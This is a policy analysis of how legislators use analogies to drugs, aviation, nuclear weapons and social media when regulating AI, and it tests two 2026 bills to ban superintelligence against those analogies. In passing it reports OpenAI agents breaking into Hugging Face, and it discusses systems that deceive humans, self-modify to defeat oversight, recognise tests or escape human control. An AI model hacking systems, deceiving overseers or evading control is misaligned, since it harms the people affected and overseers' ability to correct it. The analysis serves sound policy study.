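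Marcus got a better response with a comparison to drug regulation. When Senator John Kennedy demanded specific rules in plain English, Marcus proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any widespread release. Kennedy replied, "I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one." He evidently liked the proposal because he could picture it.

### The precedent that senators raised themselves

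At least five senators at the May hearing mentioned social media as a mistake they did not want to repeat. They were thinking mainly of Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from lawsuits over users' posts. Altman objected that AI "is not social media". He said a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change what it produces, although the result may then spread on other platforms.

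This comparison led to a bill. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley asked witnesses whether AI companies should get the same legal shield, were told they should not, and introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The original mistake was a particular legal provision, so the senators knew exactly which words to write. Congress had made that mistake itself, so they didn't need an expert to explain it. Comparisons with aircraft and reactors were much less useful to them.

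García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, found that comparing AI to social media persuaded some of them to plan ahead but made others defeatist. One objection was that governments can't even get videos of suicides removed from the internet, so they could hardly manage something as powerful as advanced AI. She replied that governments should act now because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That addresses the despair about timing, but not the worry that governments are bad at enforcing such rules.

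### How senators tested comparisons in July 2023

The second hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) on principles for regulation, contains more scrutiny of these comparisons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed or misused. He also described a weakness in his comparison. He said testing AI was like judging aeroplanes a few years after the invention of flight, when people knew very little about why they crashed, so regulators needed a way to add new tests as they learned. This is a better use of aviation than the usual one because it compares AI with early aviation, the period it resembles.

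Blumenthal noted that the Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of accidents and incidents, whereas AI companies had no duty to report theirs. He asked whether they should, and all three witnesses, Amodei, Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, agreed.

Russell wanted the government to be able to force dangerous AI systems off the market. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that in his experience many consumers did nothing when a product was recalled, and that a recall power would need real enforcement. He later mentioned air bags and seat belts as examples of the kind of safety measures AI needed, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect.

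Senator Amy Klobuchar rejected a comparison between labels on AI-generated content and credit card disclosures. She was worried about faked videos of politicians and thought that a small label at the end would not help. Russell pointed out that credit card companies used to hide their charges in pages of tiny print until Congress made them display the main ones prominently. Klobuchar said that a credit card could hardly be compared with a false report of a nuclear explosion. In response, Russell clarified that Congress could require a large, obvious label, such as a big red frame around any machine-made image.

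The senators were less critical of comparisons with the bomb. Bengio, discussing whether companies should release models for anyone to download, quoted Geoffrey Hinton's question about whether you would let people publish the code for nuclear bombs if they were software. Blumenthal called the comparison apt and said he had been reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer. He had qualified his own comparison with seat belts, but he did not qualify this far more dramatic one. Russell added that a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets would bear some of the blame if a customer made a bomb. Both examples assume that the model is extremely dangerous. Amodei said at the same hearing that the open models released so far posed relatively limited risks, but that he was worried about where they were heading.

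Nobody challenged Russell's account of reactor safety either. He said designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, then once in a million, and now once in 10 million. Developers of some newer designs do claim figures like these, but the American regulator's benchmark for core damage is still one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that included a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it. At a closed Senate forum that December, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for international controls on advanced AI. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued against basing policy on doomsday scenarios.

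By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, preferred the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s as a precedent. Over the previous two years, the Senate had gained a new majority and OpenAI had become a much larger business, but no change in the licensing of nuclear plants explained Altman's reversal. A witness's agreement that AI is like some other industry is therefore weak evidence that the comparison is sound, since the witness may agree to a different one when another party is in charge.

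### What ControlAI's campaign achieved

ControlAI's campaign is the best-documented attempt to persuade legislators on this subject. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and about one in three of those she met agreed to support the campaign publicly. By February 2026, she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. More than 100 parliamentarians, roughly 6% of the members of the five chambers, had signed up in support of the campaign's statement. Staff and MPs had warned her that nobody would sign it because it contained the word "extinction".

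ControlAI's campaign affected the Lords debates. Fairfax, Hunt and Foster thanked ControlAI for its support, and Baroness Ritchie thanked its advisers for their briefings. Several speakers repeated points the campaign often makes. Foster told the House that AI is grown rather than built like a machine, and Goldsmith and Clement-Jones both quoted Amodei's guess that people understand perhaps 3% of how it works.

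Its comparisons with other industries spread much less. Nobody in either debate used its examples of bridges and new drugs as models for AI. Strasburger mentioned aviation, another of its examples, but did not say that ControlAI had helped him. The four peers who thanked the organisation either drew on treaties, Warnock, social media or the idea of a more intelligent entity, or made no comparison.

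García Martínez's advice may help explain this. She reports that parliamentarians usually understand the argument about other industries and that an example can help, but warns that the conversation may drift into the example's field, such as aircraft. A briefing lasts only 45 minutes. She also wants parliamentarians to leave with points they can repeat in their own words. The phrase "grown, not built" is easier to repeat than the bridge comparison, which requires an explanation of load tests.

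This evidence can't show that analogies won the campaign its supporters, because ControlAI had no comparison group of legislators who received the same briefing without the analogies. The figures are ControlAI's own and cover people who agreed to a meeting, some of whom it had approached because they were already interested in AI. Early in a briefing, García Martínez also shows the names of people who signed a 2023 statement on extinction, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies. She describes parliamentarians scanning the list and noticing Bill Gates. They see this list before she makes the bridge analogy, so they already know by then that famous experts are worried.

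There were probably other causes as well. About 25 of the first 70 or so legislators signed up, then roughly 75 more did while ControlAI gave about 70 more briefings, so supporters were now increasing faster than briefings. Some legislators may have signed long after their meeting, but García Martínez mainly credits introductions by existing supporters, emails from constituents and the reassurance of seeing trusted colleagues sign. She adds that the harm done by AI, such as sexualised deepfakes, was becoming harder to ignore.

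The campaign's supporters signed a statement that reports the experts' warning, distinguishes specialised AI from superintelligence and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The statement doesn't mention aircraft, reactors or bridges, so supporters did not endorse an analogy by signing it.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

The experts' warning originally contained a comparison. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published it in May 2023 as a single sentence, which said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". ControlAI's campaign statement leaves out the comparison. Fairfax also left it out when he quoted the warning in the Lords, but Goldsmith quoted the warning in full.

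The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is only about importance. Someone can accept that AI deserves as much attention as pandemics without thinking that it spreads like a virus or needs a similar treaty. Governments also handle the two older risks very differently, fighting pandemics with surveillance, vaccines and hospitals, and trying to prevent nuclear war with deterrence, arms control and hotlines between capitals. The full sentence can help get AI onto a legislature's agenda, but a speaker who uses it to support a particular rule needs another argument, so ControlAI lost little by shortening the sentence.

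### Experiments on metaphor

Experiments can separate the effect of a comparison from everything else in a briefing. The best-known is a 2011 study by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. In the first of its five experiments, 485 people read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Everyone saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The participants then wrote down what Addison should do.

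Nearly three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. This difference of about 18 percentage points was larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the study. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, nearly everyone pointed to the statistics and only about 3% to the metaphor. The effect disappeared in a later experiment that put the metaphor at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in the facts that follow it.

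Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers could not reproduce the effect in four experiments published in 2014. They improved on the original study by adding a version with no metaphor, and versions without other figurative language that might have reinforced the beast or virus metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their views before they read anything. Readers became more favourable to enforcement after reading about crime, but the metaphor made no detectable difference.

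Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that Americans' views on crime had shifted since their first study, so the answers no longer divided in the same way. They found the effect again with updated measures. Their explanation may be right, but campaigners cannot rely on an effect that depends on the exact list of answers.

Combining many studies gives a more stable estimate. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found that metaphors were slightly more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.07. That is about equivalent to 53.5% of people agreeing with the message after reading the metaphor, compared with 46.5% after reading the literal version. This difference could decide a close vote, but it is much smaller than the gap in the first crime experiment.

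Researchers have mostly studied which metaphors for AI people already hold. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 from a nationally representative sample of Americans over a year and sorted them into 20 common types, including "tool" and "thief". They also used language models to score how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. During that year, people's metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. The metaphors and scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI, and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it.

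These relationships are strong for research of this kind, but they don't show what causes what. Someone who likes a chatbot may call it a friend because they already trust it. Trust in a product is also different from support for a law. A person can trust an airline and still want strict rules for aircraft, and may trust it because of those rules. To find out whether calling AI a second species increases support for licensing, researchers would have to randomly choose who sees the comparison and then ask everyone about licensing.

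### Are legislators any different?

Like the people in these experiments, most legislators know little about AI. García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with it, and their few staff had little time to learn. If metaphors work best on complex and unfamiliar subjects, as the research that Stone cites suggests, metaphors for AI should work well on legislators.

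Experience in politics doesn't seem to protect people from ordinary errors of reasoning either. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave standard decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, who made the common mistakes at least as often as other citizens did. The study did not test metaphors, but it suggests that findings about the public may apply to elected representatives too.

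Lawmakers are in a very different situation, though, from participants in the crime study, who each read one metaphor, alone, and answered at once. A peer who listened to the debate of 29 January heard Hunt cite nuclear weapons to argue for a moratorium and Markham cite them to argue against one. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed in 2004 that when people hear two opposing ways of framing an issue, they tend to choose the side that fits their existing values, so each frame has less influence than it would alone. Lawmakers also answer to parties and voters, and may have to defend their position for years. The single-metaphor experiments therefore probably overstate how much one comparison can influence lawmakers in a debate. They may be a better guide to its effect in a private briefing, where nobody argues the other side.

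In a large experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, randomly varying the message. Some versions told a story and others offered expert information. Both drew more interest than a plain message, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. The researchers measured interest by whether people in the legislators' offices clicked on links or signed up for an online event, and did not measure votes. They also tested stories rather than analogies. Still, the result suggests that vivid examples may help campaigners get a first meeting.

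ControlAI could have tested its comparisons by including them in half of its briefings, chosen at random, but it would have needed a very large effect or many more meetings. The number of briefings required in each half, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference by the usual standard, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the share who sign without the comparison and p₂ the share who sign with it. If a third normally sign and the comparison raises that to 43%, n is about 365, or 730 briefings in all. Even a jump of 18 points, as large as in the first crime experiment, would take about 230. ControlAI had given 140 in seventeen months. Campaigns in several countries could pool their meetings, or researchers could test the comparisons on legislators' staff, who are more numerous and, in García Martínez's experience, franker about what they don't understand.

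## The test applied to two bills that would ban superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London were promoting bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was promoting the British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

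Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American bill had no number on the day it was introduced (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026) and is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027. Sobel's is a backbench bill, and these rarely pass without the government's help. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

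### What the bills would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) is a one-page summary of their bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) adds details from the bill's text. The British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 sections. Sobel may have changed the draft before introducing it, so anyone who quotes it should check the wording against Parliament's copy.

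| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and automating AI research |
| Restricted | Models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations: a pause until a new department has staff and rules, then charters for companies and approval before deployment | Improvements in "precursor skills" such as hacking; designated chip suppliers must keep a register of customers |
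| Enforcer | A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary, who may delegate to another public authority |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for companies | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Other countries | Pursue agreements and use export controls | Seek a treaty and hold two ministerial meetings a year |

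### Would the definitions cover a model on sale today?

The first of the five questions is what exactly the proposal requires. Both bills are fairly clear about who must do what, but it is hard to decide which systems count as superintelligence. The bills have to describe an ability, which somebody then has to measure, whereas a law on nuclear weapons can describe a physical device and a law on plutonium can name the element.

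The American sponsors have described that ability in three ways. On 3 September they proposed to ban systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Their summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's text, as Stan reports it, covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Only the summary's definition would cover a model that merely matched human performance.

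Some of the summary's wording appears in an earlier bill, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025 (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). Hawley's definition requires a superintelligence to match or exceed people at most tasks, work by itself for long stretches towards broad goals, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could defeat human oversight. Sanders and Casar made performance alone sufficient, so their definition covers many more systems.

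OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the wording matters. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports that an earlier version of the model gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. But when Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

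GPT-6.2 Astra probably matches human performance "across a broad range" of tasks, so the September summary would ban it. Whether it beats people at "most" tasks depends on who chooses the tasks and whether the model is compared with average people or experts. Suppose a list has 50 exam questions and 50 long projects, and the model beats people on 45 of the questions and 5 of the projects. Its total is 50 out of 100, which isn't "most". If an official replaced one failed project with a question on which the model beats people, the total would rise to 51 and the model would become illegal under that test.

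The American bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra could do this, and letting a model try would not be a safe way to find out. The summary's version included "undermining the U.S. government", which an effective propaganda tool might be able to do.

The new department would decide these questions with advice from a board of experts. But the pause would start immediately, before the department existed, so prosecutors and courts would presumably have to interpret the law in the meantime.

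Casar also pointed to what Roll Call describes as a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every current chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a literal ban on systems that can deceive people would cover all of them. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. An aide would have to check whether the bill's text treats these characteristics as warning signs, which would lead to an inspection, or as grounds for a ban, which would take GPT-6.2 Astra off the market.

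The British draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is better than a definition that compares AI with human intelligence, because it describes the danger itself. GPT-6.2 Astra probably falls outside it. A prosecutor could argue that a model which helps criminals cover their tracks "circumvents" the police, but would still have to convince a jury that the model could seriously damage national security.

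The draft would affect today's models mainly through its rules on precursors. One precursor skill is the ability to break into computer systems independently, which OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Work designed to materially improve that skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. If the improvement was unintended, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk, then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. Companies that train models to find and repair software flaws would have reason to worry, since the same training can make a model better at exploiting those flaws.

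Automating AI research would carry the same sentence. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments. Under the draft, this would be a crime if the model materially influences the methods, unless a person has approved each material stage in advance. The Home Secretary would first have to specify these skills and activities in regulations, so what the British ban covers in practice would depend heavily on one minister.

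### Checking the nuclear penalty

The second question is what the source's rule did, when the authorities adopted it, and what it cost. Sanders and Casar call their 20-year maximum sentence "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The relevant American laws are section 2272 of Title 42 of the US Code and section 832 of Title 18.

| Offence | Prison term | Law |
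|---|---|---|
| Knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life | 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) |
| Wilfully operating a reactor without a licence | Up to 10 years, or up to life if the aim is to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme | Up to 20 years | 18 U.S.C. 832(a) |
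| Developing a radiological weapon without authority | Any term, up to life | 18 U.S.C. 832(c) |

So the sponsors' comparison is accurate for someone who helps a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism get a bomb, but wrong for the offence they name, developing a nuclear weapon. The minimum sentence for that offence is five years longer than the maximum in their bill.

The bill's 20-year penalty would also apply to anyone who evades the pause on advanced models. Evading the pause is more like running a reactor without a licence, which ordinarily carries a maximum of 10 years, than like building a bomb. An aide who followed the nuclear comparison would therefore propose at least 25 years for breaking the ban and at most 10 for breaking the pause. The nuclear statutes don't justify choosing 20 years for both, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

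In Britain, developing a nuclear weapon carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, so the maximum sentence in ControlAI's draft matches British nuclear law. Its fines instead follow the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and uses the same figures of £18 million and 10% of turnover. A company with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion could owe £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day that the offence continued. The draft mistakenly ties the penalty for ignoring the required precautions to section 13(7), which imposes a duty on the Home Secretary. The developers' offence is in section 13(9).

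Private atomic bomb-making has been illegal in the United States since 1946, but Congress added the 25-year minimum and the offence of helping terrorists only in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public loses almost nothing from these laws, because nobody has a lawful business making atomic bombs. It might lose much more from a ban on superintelligence, which would also rule out whatever good such a system could do. The British draft expressly rejects good intentions as a defence.

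### Borrowed words

Some of the analogies in the bills are harder to see because each consists of a single term. "Precursor" and "challenge inspection" are terms from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In that treaty, a precursor is a chemical used to make a toxic one, and a challenge inspection is an inspection that one member demands of another at short notice. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

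The word "precursor" fits computing power, one of the draft's three kinds, because suppliers can count chips much as they count drums of chemicals. It fits skills badly. A precursor chemical sits in a warehouse until somebody uses it, but the ability to hack is part of the model and may improve when developers train the model on something else, such as ordinary programming. The draft evidently allows for this, since it would have developers look for other abilities that might spill over into the forbidden ones.

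The American bill's "charter" resembles a bank charter, which a company needs before it can take deposits. Bank regulators can revoke a charter, and they also know how to close a bank without losing the depositors' money. A "corporate death penalty" for an AI company would need a similar plan for its models, because somebody would have to keep the weights from being stolen or sold while the company closed.

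### What makes a weapons ban work

The third question is which feature made the rule work, and the fourth is whether AI has it. Long prison sentences can deter people from building nuclear bombs partly because anyone who shapes plutonium into the core of a weapon knows what it is for. AI developers, however, often discover what a model can do only after training it. ControlAI's draft deals with this by punishing recklessness as well as intent, but a jury would then have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done in a field where experts disagree.

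In another respect, severe penalties may be better suited to AI than to bombs. People who want to give a bomb to terrorists may not care much about prison, whereas the executives of a large AI company have a great deal to lose, and investigators know where to find them. This argument applies to executives in general, so it supports severe penalties for fraud equally well.

Prison sentences are also probably a small part of the reason why no private group has built a nuclear weapon. The scarcity of the material matters more. Both bills aim for a treaty, and the British draft requires the government to seek one with adequate inspection, so their international parts depend on AI having something that inspectors can find and count. The largest training runs do, since they need data centres that are very hard to hide. The American threshold of 10²⁵ operations is much lower than that. An Nvidia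 H100, a common AI chip since 2023, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run at the threshold takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days.

A company could do this with 10,000 chips in a month, or 1,000 chips in under ten months. A thousand chips with their cooling need only about 1.4 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's Abilene site is due to use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed the threshold in 2023. A domestic regulator could still enforce the limit through cloud companies' records, but foreign inspectors could easily miss a run of that size.

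British and American law both let the government make nuclear weapons while forbidding everyone else to. ControlAI's British draft goes further and would bind the Crown, so the British army couldn't build a superintelligence either. The American summary refers to any "person or entity", and an aide should ask whether that includes the Pentagon.

Sobel has compared the harm that superintelligence could do to a nuclear strike. Little in the bill depends on this comparison. The register of chip customers, the inspections and the protection for whistleblowers would make sense even if the danger were much smaller. Only a very serious harm would justify the life sentence, but the draft applies it to any system that can do "serious damage" to national security, which could fall far short of a nuclear strike. If Sobel wants the comparison to support the sentence, he should raise the threshold in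 the definition.

### Precedents that point elsewhere

The fifth question is whether an equally good precedent supports a different rule. Opponents of both bills can cite the usual practice of regulating products through existing agencies. On 1–2 September, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new regulators for AI. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thinks governments need not treat each new invention as unprecedented. This is good advice about AI in banks and hospitals, but it doesn't deal with an accident inside a laboratory, before there is any product for existing agencies to regulate.

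Supporters of a ban also have a better precedent than nuclear weapons. Britain prohibited human reproductive cloning in 2001, before anyone was known to have done it, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Parliament didn't wait for a treaty, and the United Nations later adopted only a non-binding declaration. The law worked without a comparison to any weapon because it named one physical act, placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, so doctors could tell exactly what was illegal. However, as with the 14-day limit on embryo research, no company had invested billions in doing what the law prohibited, and neither superintelligence bill prohibits an act as easy to identify.

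### Which provisions need an analogy

| Provision | What it depends on | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers record large customers and report suspicions (UK) | The government needs to know who has the computing power | Yes, without any analogy |
| Inspectors may test a model without the developer watching (UK) | Developers could train a model to pass tests they have seen | Yes, though the model may still recognise a test |
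| Self-reporting and protection for whistleblowers (UK) | People hide mistakes when they fear punishment | Yes, but the reports would go to those who enforce the law |
| Approval before deployment (US) | A regulator can judge the evidence, as with drugs and reactors | For specified dangers, but not for safety in general |
| Nuclear-style sentences (both) | Harm on a nuclear scale, and developers who know what they are building | The first is disputed and the second often false |
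| Treaty aims (both) | Something scarce that inspectors can count | For very large training runs, but not for copied models |
| A permanent ban (both) | The second species argument | As a reason for caution, but not for permanence |

The provisions that can be justified without an analogy could go into a separate bill, and legislators who reject a ban could vote for it. They would still have to consider the cost to suppliers and the risk that a government would misuse what it learned.

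The permanent ban depends most on the second species argument in the American bill. Under its main definition, a system is illegal because it outperforms people, whether or not it has harmed or threatened anyone. Sanders told Cappelletti his reason was that a system smarter than humans "could act independently of human control". That is reasonable cause for caution while developers cannot show that such a system's goals are acceptable. But researchers may learn how to verify a model's goals, and neither bill sets out what a developer would then have to prove.

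A future legislature could repeal the ban, but prohibiting superintelligence only until an independent body had certified a method of control and the legislature had voted to accept it would be more consistent with the argument. Supporters of a permanent ban may answer that companies would press for the vote long before the method was ready. This is a serious objection, but a comparison with gorillas can't settle it because it concerns politics and lobbying.

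The American pause has the opposite problem. It is meant to be temporary, but as Stan describes it, it would end only once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could make the pause permanent by refusing to fund the department, without ever voting for a permanent pause.

### The sponsors' case, and the countries outside the ban

The sponsors can make their case without an analogy. Sanders argues that the heads of the AI companies admit they don't fully understand their technology and are losing control of it, and he cites the July break-in. His office adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their models outran their safeguards, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. On that view, the bill mostly turns a voluntary promise into a duty. Some of the industry's staff agree. Juan Felipe Cerón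 Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement supporting the bill, quoted by Cappelletti, that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

Casar's comparisons are weaker. He called advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck" and said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Both remarks support some binding rule, but food trucks are regulated through permits and inspections, so that comparison doesn't support a ban on the most capable AI.

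Critics object that a ban in one country leaves other countries free to keep developing superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations in the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

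The objection is strongest against the British bill. Under the draft, an offence occurs only if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its managers might break the law by directing a project from there, even if the chips were in Texas. The company could avoid this by moving the managers. Most of the leading laboratories would be unaffected, and Britain would lose jobs and some of its influence over the companies that left.

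An American ban would probably slow progress at the frontier for a while, because it would restrain many of the leading developers. The length of the delay would depend on China. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, but catching up is easier than leading, and nobody knows how fast Chinese laboratories would advance with no American model to follow. Even a short delay has some value if the main danger is that any superintelligence would escape control, because it leaves more time for a treaty and for safety research. But a ban on only one side could make matters worse if the main danger is that a hostile government will control a superintelligence. The two camps often fail to address each other's arguments because each assumes a different danger.

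One country can also act before a treaty and still help to bring it about. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-damaging chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. But manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants, and no country gained power over its rivals by continuing to make the old spray cans. Both bills at least direct their governments to seek an agreement, though the British draft can only oblige ministers to try.

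### A checklist for another bill

1. For each main clause, write down who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't. Mark any clause that leaves this to later regulations.
2. Apply every definition to a model on sale today. Ask two experts to do it separately, and if they disagree, find out who would decide and on what evidence.
3. Compare the definitions in the press release, the summary and the text. Only the text will bind anyone.
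4. Look up every law that the sponsors call "similar", including its minimum sentences and the state of mind it requires.
5. Circle borrowed terms such as "precursor", "charter" and "licence". Check what each means in its original field and whether AI has the feature that made it useful there.
6. Cross out the analogies and see which clauses still have a reason behind them. Consider moving those into a bill of their own.
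7. Find what would end each ban or pause, and who could prevent that from happening.
8. Work out what the law would do if the developer moved abroad, if a foreign rival carried on, or if someone had already copied the model.
9. Name the best precedent on the other side, and ask the sponsors why theirs is better.
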